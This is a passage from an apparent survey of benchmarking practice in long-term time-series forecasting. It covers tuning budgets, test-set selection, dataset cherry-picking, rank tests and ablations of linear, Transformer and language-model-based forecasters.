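Their version uses accuracy, where higher is better, so its inequalities are reversed. The probabilities come from trials the researcher has already run, so the curve requires no extra training.

Suppose five trials gave errors of 0.180, 0.185, 0.190, 0.200 and 0.220. The expected error of a single trial is their mean, 0.195. For the best of two trials, the formula weights the five errors by 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04, which gives an expected error of 0.1874.

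This estimate is slightly pessimistic because the formula allows both draws to land on the same trial, which wastes one of them. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that, on average, the estimate makes a method look worse than it is, and they proposed averaging only over sets of different trials. The example has ten such pairs, and their best errors average 0.1855. In one of their simulations with 25 trials, the bias made the original formula rank two text classifiers in the wrong order for budgets of 20 trials or more.

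Now give two teams the same method under different names. (These numbers are invented.) Random settings produce errors spread evenly between 0.180 and 0.220, so the expected best of n trials is 0.180 + 0.040/(n + 1):

| Trials | Expected best error |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2000 |
| 5 | 0.1867 |
| 20 | 0.1819 |
| 100 | 0.1804 |

If the "new" method gets 100 trials and the "baseline" gets five, the new one is 0.0063 better on average, a gain of 3.4% even though the methods are identical. It also wins with probability 100/105, or 95%, because each of the 105 trials is equally likely to be the best. This probability is the same for any distribution of errors, as long as there are no ties.

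Most of the shortfall comes from the very small budget. Increasing the budget from five trials to 20 reduces the shortfall by 0.0048, and going from 20 to 100 reduces it by only another 0.0015. A model with many interacting settings and few good combinations would need more trials before the improvement levelled off.

The tuning budget can also decide which of two methods wins. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random hyperparameter trials each for logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a convolutional network, using both to classify film reviews by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the network did with more. A paper that reports only the final scores doesn't show that the ranking depends on the budget.

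Brigato et al. and Abdelmalak et al. used an adaptive search, in which earlier results guide later trials. This often finds good settings sooner, but the formula doesn't apply because the trials aren't independent.

### Choosing on validation data

All of this assumes that researchers pick the best trial by its validation error and then measure only that model on the test data. If they pick by test error instead, luck lowers the reported error, as it does when a team reports only its best seed. For example, if 20 settings all have a true error of 0.200 and their measured test errors have a standard deviation of 0.003, the lowest measured error would be about 0.194 on average. Picking by error on separate validation data, whose noise is independent of the noise in the test data, would leave the expected test error at 0.200.

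In the example of the two teams, some settings really were better than others, and that kind of advantage carries over to the test. The two effects can add up, because a team that runs 100 trials and chooses by test score gets both a better model and a test score that overstates how good the model is.

The look-back window is also a hyperparameter. The CycleNet errors in the table above are test errors, so anyone who quotes 0.416 for ETTh1 because 336 steps gave the lowest error has tuned on the test data, even if each individual run used that data only for evaluation. Brigato and colleagues avoided this by using validation loss to choose all settings, including the window. They then trained the chosen configuration with three seeds.

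### When equal budgets are not enough

Tuning every model equally can still produce a poor baseline. With their 20 trials, Abdelmalak and colleagues got an average error of 0.289 for DLinear on Weather. The original DLinear paper's scores average 0.246 over the same horizons, and the search included that paper's 336-step window. Even with a 96-step window, DLinear's scores in IndexNet's table average 0.265. Some other difference in protocol may be partly responsible, because PatchTST's error was also higher than in its own paper (0.245 against 0.226). On Electricity and Traffic, the same search improved slightly on DLinear's published averages.

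Isensee and colleagues point out that most medical segmentation methods come without instructions for adapting them to a new dataset, so whoever re-runs one has to make many decisions by hand, such as the size of the block of scan that the network processes at once. They consider these manual choices error-prone even when every method gets an equal tuning budget. They want developers to supply adaptation rules with each new method, or to build the method into a self-configuring framework such as nnU-Net.

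Long training times strengthen their case. They list 9 hours on a data-centre graphics card for the original nnU-Net and 233 hours for the slowest model they tested. If each trial took that long, a search of 40 trials would take 15 days for the first and more than a year for the second. Good rules for choosing settings are very useful when there is time for only a handful of trials.

In their own benchmark, they configured each method with its self-configuration if it had one, then the published configuration for the most similar dataset, and otherwise the default. If training failed to converge, they lowered the learning rate until it did. This leaves little room for favouritism, but it doesn't search for the best settings, and a learning rate that converges can still be far from the best one.

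nnU-Net's rules were developed around the convolutional U-Net, so a Transformer placed in the same framework inherits choices that may not suit it. Isensee and colleagues, who ran the comparison, also develop nnU-Net. These concerns are weaker for most of the models they tested, because the models' own developers had built them in nnU-Net. The exception was SwinUNETR, a Transformer in two versions, which Isensee and colleagues moved into nnU-Net because its configuration instructions were incomplete.

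They could check the effect of the move for the first version, because Auto3DSeg, a competing self-configuring framework, also includes SwinUNETR. The network scored higher inside nnU-Net on five of six datasets, with a Dice score of 81.3% against 52.8% on KiTS, although Auto3DSeg started it from pre-trained weights and nnU-Net trained it from scratch. So the move seems to have helped SwinUNETR, though a specialist might have helped it more. Isensee and colleagues also point out that the best network within Auto3DSeg was convolutional, so the advantage of such networks isn't unique to nnU-Net. This evidence is weaker, because Auto3DSeg supplied only one Transformer for the comparison.

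Auto3DSeg's results may depend on the expertise of the people running it. Its developers won the 2023 KiTS contest with it, but when Isensee and colleagues ran it with its default configuration, it did worse than the original nnU-Net on every dataset. It remained uncompetitive after they followed an official tutorial and gave it more computing power. They reasonably count this against its automatic configuration. However, the same result would be expected if expert users know things about a framework that its tutorial leaves out, and nnU-Net's own experts ran nnU-Net in this comparison.

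On balance, automatic configuration is better than equal trials for showing what a hospital would get if it installed and ran a method. It is less convincing as a test of architecture alone. A modest search around nnU-Net's defaults, with the same number of trials for the U-Net and the Transformer, would help separate the two questions. SwinUNETR took 15 hours to train in nnU-Net, so 20 trials on one dataset would take about two weeks on a single GPU.

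## Re-running forecasting models under one protocol

Equal tuning is of little use unless the models are also trained side by side on the same data. Brigato and colleagues, whose tuning experiments are described above, did this in their 2025 preprint for the five models that then led the TSLib leaderboard: DLinear; PatchTST; iTransformer, which treats each whole series as one unit and applies attention across the series; TimeMixer, which combines versions of a series at several time scales; and TimeXer, a Transformer with attention both within and across series.

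They used seven standard datasets (the four ETT sets, Electricity, Weather and Exchange) and seven mostly much larger ones, including brain recordings, rainfall and pedestrian counts. Each model had the 40-trial search and three seeds described above. The journal version, by Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, extends the comparison to eight models and about 5,000 trained networks. It comes to the same conclusion, that slight changes to the set-up can change which model seems best. The detailed results below are from the preprint:

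| Model | Wins claimed in its own paper | Average rank when re-run | Datasets won when re-run | ETT error, published | ETT error, re-run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DLinear | 50% | 3.21 | 3 | 0.370 | 0.378 |
| PatchTST | 88% | 2.93 | 3 | 0.338 | 0.336 |
| iTransformer | 33% | 2.93 | 2 | 0.383 | 0.344 |
| TimeMixer | 94% or 81% | 3.00 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.349 |
| TimeXer | 86% | 2.93 | 3 | 0.363 | 0.346 |

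The first column of numbers gives the share of tests in which the model had the lowest MSE in the paper that introduced it. TimeMixer has two figures, one for identical settings and one for searched settings. Ranks run from 1 for the best model on a dataset to 5 for the worst, so five equally good models would each average 3.

(The preprint's main results table repeats TimeMixer's ETTm2 score in the Electricity row. An appendix gives 0.156 for Electricity, and the published ranks only work out with that value, so the slip doesn't affect them.)

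The claimed win rates don't contradict each other, because each model was mostly compared with older ones. But if each model had improved on the last, the newest should have the best average rank when they are all run together. Instead, TimeXer (2024) has the same average rank as PatchTST (2022).

iTransformer's error on the ETT datasets fell by 10% compared with its own paper, which used a 96-step window. TimeMixer's rose by 5%. One could argue that the search didn't do TimeMixer justice, since Brigato and colleagues restricted its size to save memory. They reply that the settings its developers had chosen all lay within the restricted range.

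### Choosing datasets and horizons

Averaged over all 14 datasets, iTransformer had an MSE of 0.57, 20% lower than the 0.71 of the next best model, TimeXer. Nearly all of that lead comes from MotorImagery, a dataset of 64-channel brain recordings on which errors are many times larger than on most other datasets. iTransformer's MSE there was 1.69, compared with 3.65 for TimeXer. Without MotorImagery, iTransformer is still first, but its lead is only 0.6%.

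TimeMixer's average error over the datasets was 2,408. On Exchange, at a horizon of 336, its mean error over three seeds was about 135,000, while its best seed scored 1.58, so at least one training run must have failed badly. Because an average rank uses only the order of the models, such a failure counts as one last place, and the size of iTransformer's win on MotorImagery has no effect.

Brigato and colleagues also averaged over six datasets (the ETT sets, Weather and Exchange) and left out one horizon at a time. TimeMixer isn't in this comparison:

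| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.437 |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.418 |
| 336 | 0.335 | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.318 |

Three different models win, depending on which horizon is left out. Surprisingly, DLinear wins when the 336-step horizon is dropped, but only because of its results on Exchange, a set of daily exchange rates. On Exchange, DLinear's error was 0.57 at 720 days, while the other three models' errors were between 1.46 and 1.64. At 336 days it was the worst of the four, with an error of 2.21. If Exchange is dropped along with the 336-step horizon, DLinear comes last, with 0.343 against 0.308 to 0.317 for the others. The Exchange test period has about 1,500 days, only enough for two non-overlapping 720-day stretches, so a single episode in the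 currency markets could easily produce this result.

A model's share of wins also depends on how a paper counts them. iTransformer had the lowest MSE in 33.3% of tests when Brigato and colleagues counted every dataset and horizon separately. Its developers also reported averages over the horizons and over the four ETT datasets, and counted that way, its share was 71.4%. Averaging the ETT datasets turns up to four losses into one. There is a good argument for averaging them, since ETTh1 and ETTm1 record the same electrical transformer at different intervals, as do ETTh2 and ETTm2. But researchers who choose how to count after seeing the results can find a good reason to pick the method that favors their model.

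*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) compares 13 models on 13 datasets to measure how much the choice of datasets can affect which model looks best. There are 715 ways to choose four of the datasets, and with the right choice, a researcher could present any of six models (46%) as the best.

The same exercise works even better on the results of Brigato and colleagues. For each of their five models, there are four datasets on which it has the best average rank:

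| Model | Four favourable datasets | Its average rank on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DLinear | ETTm2, Electricity, AustraliaRainfall, KDDCup2018 | 1.25 |
| PatchTST | ETTh1, ETTm1, Weather, PedestrianCounts | 1.25 |
| iTransformer | ETTh1, MotorImagery, TDBrain, BeijingAir | 1.50 |
| TimeMixer | ETTh2, Electricity, BenzeneConcentration, PedestrianCounts | 1.25 |
| TimeXer | Weather, Exchange, TDBrain, AustraliaRainfall | 1.25 |

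Any of these lists would look normal in a paper. This doesn't show that researchers pick datasets this way, but a reader who sees only four can't rule it out.

### Testing the ranks

Brigato and colleagues built a sixth model, iPatch, to show that a modest but reliable claim is possible. iPatch extends iTransformer with a second attention step along each series. It had the best average rank of the six models, 3.07, which in many papers would be enough to call it state of the art.

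They then applied the Friedman test, which asks whether average ranks differ more than they would if all the models were equally good. With k models and N datasets, each model's average rank R should be close to (k + 1)/2. The test adds up the squared deviations from that value:

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

Here N = 14 and k = 6, so the factor in front is 4 and the expected rank is 3.5. The six average ranks were 3.71 (DLinear), 3.50 (PatchTST), 3.71 (iTransformer), 3.57 (TimeMixer), 3.43 (TimeXer) and 3.07 (iPatch). Their squared deviations from 3.5 add up to 0.286, and multiplying by 4 gives a statistic of 1.14. The p-value is 0.95, so six equally good models would produce ranks at least this uneven 95% of the time.

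Next, Brigato and colleagues compared the models in pairs with the sign test. It counts the datasets on which one model beats the other and treats each dataset as a coin toss. Only one pair stood out. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets, for which they report a significant p-value of 0.05. The chance of 11 or more heads in 14 tosses is

$$\frac{364+91+14+1}{2^{14}}=\frac{470}{16{,}384}\approx 0.029$$

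This one-sided p-value is appropriate if only a win for iPatch was of interest. The two-sided value, which also counts equally lopsided results in favour of iTransformer, is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Brigato and colleagues tested all 15 pairs of the six models. If the models were equally good, each pair would have a 0.057 chance of a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 3, so about 0.86 such pairs would be expected among the 15. Finding one is therefore roughly what chance alone would produce. Holm's correction, a common adjustment for multiple tests, requires the smallest of the 15 p-values to be below 0.05/15, or 0.0033, at its strictest step. With 14 datasets, that takes at least 13 wins.

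Stopping earlier is also common. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020), for example, planned to run a Friedman test first and compare pairs, with Holm's correction, only if that test found a difference. Under this rule, a p-value of 0.95 would have ended the analysis before any comparison of iPatch with iTransformer.

The comparison between iPatch and iTransformer arguably needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because iPatch is a modified iTransformer and this was the obvious comparison to plan in advance. But the sign test also assumes that the datasets are independent. iPatch won on all four ETT datasets, though by only 0.0005 on ETTh2. If those four count as one dataset, iPatch has eight wins out of 11, and even the one-sided p-value rises to 0.11.

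The preprint's one positive claim, that iPatch statistically outperforms its predecessor, is poorly supported. iPatch may be a little better on most datasets, but its average MSE is worse (0.604 against 0.570) because it did worse on MotorImagery. This doesn't affect the main conclusion, and if anything simplifies it by removing the one exception.

### Why earlier joint benchmarks disagree

Brigato and colleagues summarise three earlier benchmarks that ran many forecasting models together and reached different conclusions. TSLib, a benchmark and code library, compares 12 deep learning models on nine datasets for long-term forecasting. Its developers conclude that Transformers, in particular iTransformer and PatchTST, forecast best. BasicTS+ includes 11 long-term forecasting models. Its developers conclude that Transformers do best on series with clear, stable patterns, but that simple models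 such as DLinear do about as well where the patterns are unclear. In their TFB benchmark, Qiu and colleagues likewise favour linear models for data with strong trends or shifts.

Even within TSLib, the ranking depends on the tuning. These are its three best models, with the MSE averaged over datasets:

| Settings | iTransformer | N-BEATS | PatchTST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical for all models | 0.342 | 0.371 | 0.373 |
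| Searched for each model | 0.317 | 0.313 | 0.305 |

The search exactly reverses the ranking. N-BEATS, a 2020 network without attention, is second both with and without the search, and its result with searched settings is better than iTransformer's. This makes it hard to credit the results to Transformers as a class. Yet the papers that introduced the later leaders don't compare them with N-BEATS.

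The benchmarks also differ in their forecast horizons and scoring. For long-term forecasting, BasicTS+ uses only a horizon of 336 and reports each model's best result over four window lengths. TFB reports all four horizons but bases its analysis of data characteristics on a horizon of 96. TSLib averages errors, so datasets with large errors count most, whereas BasicTS+ and TFB count wins regardless of margin. According to Brigato and colleagues, none of the three used a statistical test.

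Which models an analysis discusses also matters. Brigato and colleagues point out that the BasicTS+ analysis of unclear patterns leaves out PatchTST, although it performs about as well as the linear models in the full results.

To test the advice, they compared PatchTST with DLinear at a horizon of 96 on one dataset of each kind. PatchTST did better on both, which they take as contradicting BasicTS+. But the margin was 8% on PedestrianCounts, which has a clear daily cycle, and only 1% on Exchange, which doesn't. This is roughly what we would expect if Transformers help on clear patterns and make little difference elsewhere, though two datasets are too few to settle the question.

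### Testing components instead of whole models

A joint re-run can show that two models perform equally well without explaining why either works. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that fair tuning and better datasets are therefore not enough. For example, papers credit a new attention mechanism for a gain that may come from a choice they barely mention.

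One such choice is whether all series share the same parameters. A global model uses one set for every series, a local model has a separate set for each, and a hybrid adds a few series-specific parameters to a shared model. TimeMixer is a hybrid, because its normalisation step has parameters for each series, but Moretti and colleagues could only tell this from the code. iTransformer is global. They ran both models both ways, and these are the errors on Electricity at a horizon of 96:

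| Model | Shared parameters only | With series-specific parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iTransformer | 0.154 (as designed) | 0.139 |
| TimeMixer | 0.180 | 0.151 (as designed) |

TimeMixer is slightly better than iTransformer when both are run as designed, but iTransformer is clearly better when both models have series-specific parameters or when neither does. Adding these parameters doesn't always help. On Traffic, they raised iTransformer's error from 0.409 to 0.435.

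Another hidden difference is that iTransformer originally received calendar features, such as the time of day, and PatchTST did not. When Moretti and colleagues gave PatchTST these features, its error fell by 7% on Traffic and by 13% on Solar, a dataset of solar power output.

They also tested iTransformer's best-known idea, attention across series, by replacing it with a plain layer that treats each series separately. On Electricity, Weather and Traffic the error changed by 0.003 or less, and on Solar it fell from 0.208 to 0.194, so attention across series didn't help on these datasets. They didn't run this experiment on MotorImagery, where iTransformer had its large lead and where the result would be very informative.

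Simple standard networks came close to the published models once they had the same inputs and similar tuning. One difference remained on Traffic, where PatchTST scored 0.345 and the next best model, a standard Transformer, scored 0.362. The standard deviation over three seeds was at most 0.003, so this gap of about 5% is unlikely to be due to the seed.

Moretti and colleagues propose a "forecasting model card", a short form that developers would publish with each model. Developers would list the window length, which parameters the series share, the scaling, and any extra inputs. They would also describe how the model processes time and relations between series, how its computing requirements grow, and whether it can forecast series that weren't in its training data. The card would help readers notice when two models differ in more than the advertised idea, though it wouldn't make a comparison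 fair by itself.

One objection is that contests between whole models have worked well in other fields, such as image recognition and protein structure prediction. A user who only wants accurate forecasts may also not care which component produces them. Moretti and colleagues accept some of this, but reply that whole-model comparisons are too brittle to guide the design of the next model.

Two larger projects systematically break models into their components. In *TIMERECIPE*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe forecasters as combinations of a few modules. PatchTST, for instance, combines normalisation, patches (short segments of the input) and a Transformer applied along the time dimension. They ran more than 10,000 experiments with over 100 combinations and report that an exhaustive search can find combinations that beat published models. That is plausible, but the best of 100 combinations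 will score well partly by luck unless the researchers choose it using validation data.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Holistic Models*, present a benchmark called TSCOMP with 49 components, such as ways of normalising, types of network and loss functions. These allow over a million combinations in theory. Liang and colleagues therefore chose about 136 models per horizon so that every compatible pair of components appears together in at least one model. They tested these on 13 datasets and calculated how much of the explained variation in error each choice accounts for:

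| Design choice | Share of explained variation |
| --- | --- |
| Normalising the series | 63.0% |
| Treating each series separately or jointly | 11.1% |
| How the model divides its input into units | 7.1% |
| Loss function | 5.4% |
| Splitting off the trend | 3.2% |
| Attention across series | 3.2% |
| Length of the look-back window | 1.6% |

The network architecture stage as a whole, which includes attention across series, accounts for 8.0%.

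Normalisation here mostly means rescaling each input window by its own mean and standard deviation, then reversing the rescaling on the forecast. If a customer's last window averaged 340 kWh with a standard deviation of 40 kWh, a reading of 380 kWh becomes 1, and a forecast of 0.5 converts back to 360 kWh. The rescaling helps when consumption is higher or lower in the test period than in training.

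The 63% depends on which options were in the pool. One option was no normalisation, and most of the effect seems to come from that. The two best normalisation methods were almost equally good. PatchTST and iTransformer both normalise each window, so this choice can't explain the gaps between them, but it could explain part of their gains over Informer, Autoformer and DLinear, which do not. The look-back window's share is small compared with the damage from leaving out normalisation, but the window could still matter between two models that are otherwise alike.

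Liang and colleagues then trained a program to predict good combinations of components for new datasets. The resulting models, built from simple networks, did best in 10 of 14 long-term forecasting comparisons. But each entry averaged the forecasts of five models, while most rivals were single models. Averaging usually reduces error by itself, so these results aren't strong evidence that the chosen components were better.

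### What a tie can mean

Models may tie because of the datasets they are tested on. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeking SOTA* that the standard forecasting datasets mostly have strong daily, weekly or yearly cycles, which even simple models capture. Once every model has learned the cycle, there may be little left to predict. Saqur and colleagues want harder data with sudden breaks and changing volatility. Brigato and colleagues likewise found substantial differences between models on only two of their 14 datasets, MotorImagery and BenzeneConcentration, and recommend looking for more datasets that separate the models.

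A dataset that can't separate good models from better ones can't show that forecasting research has stopped making progress, but it can't support a reported gain either. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto also criticize papers for declaring winners based on marginal reductions in average error over a small set of datasets.

An average can also hide real gains on some kinds of series. Saqur and colleagues illustrate this with an invented contest across several sports, in which one contestant gets the best overall score but loses to the specialist in each sport. iTransformer's error on MotorImagery was less than half that of any of the other four re-run models, which matters a lot to someone who works with such recordings. Liang and colleagues found that modelling each series separately helps on average but does relatively worse on datasets whose series are strongly correlated. That comparison used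 only the three most and three least correlated datasets, so the finding needs more testing before it can guide the choice of model.

Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none. If a new model beats an old one on 70% of the datasets a user might care about, a test on 14 datasets would probably miss the difference. The new model would need at least 12 wins to pass a two-sided sign test at the 5% level, and it would get them only about 16% of the time. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take roughly 50 independent datasets, though a test that also uses the size of each win, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, may need fewer. The re-run by Brigato and colleagues is therefore strong evidence against a model that wins almost everywhere, but it could easily miss one that wins somewhat more often than it loses.

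## Testing new forecasting models against very simple ones

When well-tuned neural forecasters score nearly the same, a much simpler model might have done as well. Researchers can check this by adding one to the comparison, such as a linear regression or a rule that repeats yesterday's values. If it scores as well as a Transformer with ten million parameters, then attention and the other components aren't responsible for the reported gain on that benchmark, though they may still help on other data. The simple model also needs a sensible look-back window and some tuning, because otherwise a loss could just reflect a poor setup.

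### One linear layer against five Transformers

The best-known test of this kind dates from 2022. Informer and its successors had been beating older methods that forecast one step at a time and so accumulate errors. Zeng and colleagues suspected that much of the Transformers' lead came from predicting all the steps at once. They therefore built the simplest model that also does this:

$$\hat{y}=Wx$$

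Here x holds the last L values of one series, ŷ holds the next H values, and W is an H × L matrix of weights shared by all series. They also tested two variants of this model, DLinear and NLinear. NLinear subtracts the last value of the window before applying W and adds it back afterwards.

Depending on the horizon, the best of the three linear models beat the best of five Transformers by 17 to 27% on Electricity, 26 to 30% on Traffic and 1 to 13% on ETTh1. The linear models had a longer look-back window, which accounts for about half of DLinear's margin on one Weather test. Zeng and colleagues also copied the scores of four of the five Transformers from the FEDformer paper. Picking the best of three linear variants after the test also inflates the linear models' advantage. On ETTh2 at a horizon of 720, for example, only NLinear beat FEDformer, with an error of 0.394 against 0.463, while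 DLinear scored 0.605 and the plain linear model 0.698.

Another of their experiments avoids the problem of unequal windows. They simplified Informer in stages, always with 96 steps of input:

| Version | Exchange, 96 | Exchange, 720 | ETTh1, 96 | ETTh1, 720 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informer | 0.847 | 2.478 | 0.865 | 1.181 |
| Linear layers in place of attention | 1.003 | 2.102 | 0.613 | 0.902 |
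| Input embedding and linear layers only | 0.173 | 2.026 | 0.454 | 1.051 |
| One linear layer | 0.084 | 0.763 | 0.400 | 0.515 |

Not every step reduced the error, but the single layer had by far the lowest error in all four columns. This is strong evidence that Informer's added complexity made its forecasts less accurate on these two datasets. The finding doesn't necessarily apply to PatchTST and other later Transformers, which work differently.

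Zeng and colleagues also shuffled the values in the input window, which should make a model less accurate if it relies on their order. On Exchange, the linear model's error rose by 27%, while the errors of FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer changed by about 0.1%. On ETTh1, which has a clear daily cycle, FEDformer's error rose by 73% but Informer's by only 2%. So FEDformer did use the order of the values when there was a pattern to find, while Informer mostly did not.

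### DLinear is an ordinary regression

After 2022, researchers proposed additional linear forecasters, each with an extra step meant to improve accuracy. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, proved that several of them can produce exactly the same forecasts.

The argument for DLinear takes two lines. Let C be the weights that it applies to the moving average of the window, and B the weights that it applies to the remainder. A moving average is itself a weighted sum, so we can write it as a fixed matrix M. With b for the constant terms, the forecast is

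$$\hat{y}=B(x-Mx)+C\,Mx+b=(B-BM+CM)\,x+b$$

The expression in brackets is a single H × L matrix, so every DLinear model is an ordinary linear regression. The converse also holds, because for any regression with weights A, setting B = C = A makes the M terms cancel and leaves Ax + b. DLinear has twice as many parameters, but its smoothing adds nothing that a plain regression can't do. For example, a weight of 0.6 on the average of the last three readings is the same as a weight of 0.2 on each reading.

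FITS is also equivalent to linear regression if it keeps all its frequencies and the window is about as long as the horizon or longer. NLinear is slightly more restricted because each row of its weight matrix must sum to one, so raising every reading in the window by 10 units raises every forecast by 10 units. Models that rescale each window by its own mean and standard deviation, such as RLinear, have the same restriction, and their constant term grows with the window's standard deviation.

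Developers usually train these models gradually, like neural networks. But the training error of a linear regression has a single lowest point (provided that the training data are varied enough), and a standard formula finds it directly:

$$\hat{W}=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

Each row of X is one training window with a 1 added for the constant term, and the matching row of Y holds the H values that followed. Toner and Darlow compared this exact solution with the gradually trained models on eight datasets at four horizons. It was generally better in 23 of the 32 settings, but most differences were tiny. On Electricity at a horizon of 96, for example, all nine versions scored 0.133 or 0.134.

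If one linear model reportedly beats another by 10%, the likely causes are the look-back window, normalisation and training rather than a better way of representing the series. Normalisation can matter a great deal. On ETTh2 at a horizon of 720, the exact regression had an error of 0.900 without normalisation and 0.380 with it. The version without normalisation overfits badly, and the plain linear model did better (0.619) when trained gradually and stopped early. A benchmark that includes only regression without normalisation could therefore make a neural model look far better than it is. TFB's advice to use linear models on data with strong shifts probably also depends on which linear model is used.

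On Weather at a horizon of 96, Toner and Darlow's exact regression scored 0.142, well below the DLinear scores of 0.168 to 0.198 listed earlier and below IndexNet's 0.155 with a shorter window. Ait Yahia and colleagues also solved a linear regression directly on this test, with 720 steps of input, but got 0.168. They used one set of weights for all 21 weather series. Toner and Darlow may have fitted separate weights to each series, which would make theirs a different baseline under the same name.

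### Where regression does well and where it fails

Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted their regressions to show what a few weights can achieve without any network. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and chose the strength of the penalty on validation data. They also scored the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last day and has no parameters. These are the errors at a horizon of 96:

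| Dataset | Seasonal naive | Small regression | Full regression (69,120 weights) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETTh1 | 0.512 | 0.371 (120 weights) | 0.373 |
| ETTm2 | 0.263 | 0.198 (30 weights) | 0.162 |
| Electricity | 0.321 | 0.140 (120 weights) | 0.133 |
| Traffic | 1.217 | 0.393 (120 weights) | 0.385 |
| Weather | 0.317 | 0.214 (30 weights) | 0.168 |
| Exchange | 0.081 (last value) | 0.105 (120 weights) | 0.084 |

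The small regression shares its weights the same way SparseTSF does. On the hourly datasets in this table, it comes within about 5% of the full regression. It does poorly on ETTm2 and Weather, where the readings are more frequent and the recent past matters more than the daily cycle.

The learned regressions beat the seasonal naive forecast by at least 21% on every dataset except Exchange. Exchange has no daily or weekly cycle, and the best forecast is the latest exchange rate. Repeating the last rate, a rule with no parameters, had an error of 0.810 at a horizon of 720 days, against 0.916 for the full regression. In the joint re-run described earlier, PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer all had errors above 1.4 on this test, so repeating the last rate would probably have beaten all three, even allowing for differences in protocol. Zeng and colleagues found in 2022 that repeating the last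 value beat every Transformer on Exchange, with an error of 0.081 against FEDformer's 0.148 at a horizon of 96. Yet Ait Yahia and colleagues report that papers almost never include such a forecast.

Among the standard datasets, Traffic is the clearest case where more complex models are more accurate. With 720 steps of input, PhaseFormer's developers measured average errors of 0.410 for FITS, 0.413 for SparseTSF and 0.418 for TimeBase, which are all linear, compared with 0.394 for PatchTST and 0.386 for PhaseFormer. Restricted weights don't explain the 4 to 6% gap between FITS and the two non-linear models, because the small regression was at most 2% worse than the full one on Traffic. The gap more likely comes from something that no linear model can represent, though this comparison comes from a single paper by developers testing their own model.

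### Taking the language model out

Some forecasting models contain a large language model, a network first trained on text. Their developers hope that a network that has learned the order of words can also use the order of numbers. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three of these models: Time-LLM, built on LLaMA, and CALF and OneFitsAll, both built on the smaller GPT-2.

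They kept the rest of each forecaster and made three changes in turn. They removed the language model entirely, replaced it with a single attention layer, or replaced it with a single Transformer block. In the last two cases the new part started from random weights. They then compared the versions on 13 datasets:

| Forecaster | Tests in which the best replacement won | Datasets where plain removal gave a lower / equal / higher MSE |
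| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-LLM | 26 of 26 | 8 / 1 / 4 |
| CALF | 22 of 26 | 8 / 0 / 5 |
| OneFitsAll | 19 of 26 | 6 / 1 / 6 |

The 26 tests use two error measures on each dataset. They compare the language model with whichever of the three replacements did best, which makes the results look worse for the language model than they are. If all four versions were equally good, a replacement would win three quarters of the time, or 19.5 times out of 26. The result for OneFitsAll is what we would expect from a tie. The last column, counted from the scores that Tan and colleagues published, avoids this problem by comparing the language model only with the version that has none. Removing the language model did no consistent harm, which is enough to undermine the claim that it is worth including.

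Training Time-LLM on the Weather dataset for a horizon of 96 took 3,003 minutes, or about 50 hours, while the version without a language model took less than two minutes.

Comparing versions within one code base gives better evidence about the language model than comparing results across papers. Time-LLM's re-run MSE was higher than the published one on all eight datasets with a published score, and the published scores beat the best replacement on six of those eight. The re-run may therefore have understated Time-LLM's accuracy. However, Tan and colleagues used the original code and settings, and whatever raised Time-LLM's error may have raised the replacements' errors too. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that anyone who removes the language model but also changes the normalisation or the tuning budget is testing a different system.

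Tan and colleagues tested whether the training on text mattered by giving CALF's language model random weights and training it only on the time series. In 16 comparisons on eight datasets, this version did best eight times and the standard version three times. They also trained models on only 10% of the data, where prior knowledge should help most. Versions of CALF without a language model were better in 12 of 14 cases, and Time-LLM did about as well with its language model as without it.

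Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026; not the group behind TFB) reply in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* that these tests were too small. They argue that a language model's strength is transferring knowledge between tasks, which it cannot do when trained on one dataset at a time. They trained GPT-2-based forecasters on 55 datasets together and tested them on ten of these and on seven held-out datasets. They then repeated the training with random weights in GPT-2, and with GPT-2 removed.

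The main design converts the numbers into combinations of word representations before passing them to GPT-2. With this design, the text-trained version had the lowest error on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven new ones. With a second design, which also trains GPT-2 itself on the series, the text-trained version had the lowest error on seven of the familiar datasets and five of the new ones.

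This is weak support for familiar datasets. The main design keeps GPT-2's weights fixed, so random weights severely impair it, and that version always did worse than the one without GPT-2. The more useful comparison is between the text-trained version and the one without GPT-2. The text-trained version won six times out of ten, which is close to chance. Its six wins out of seven on new datasets are stronger evidence, although chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 6% of the time. The stronger result on new datasets makes sense, since broad prior training should matter most for unfamiliar data. It also doesn't overturn the earlier finding for the common case in which a researcher trains and tests on the same dataset. Qiu, Tong and colleagues compared their models on the new datasets with other pre-trained and language-model forecasters, not with a tuned linear regression.

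### Autoregression with more than five lags

Pre-trained forecasters, also called time series foundation models, can forecast a new series with little or no further training. Their developers often compare them mainly with each other. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the forecasters it examined had been fully compared with only one linear baseline, DLinear.

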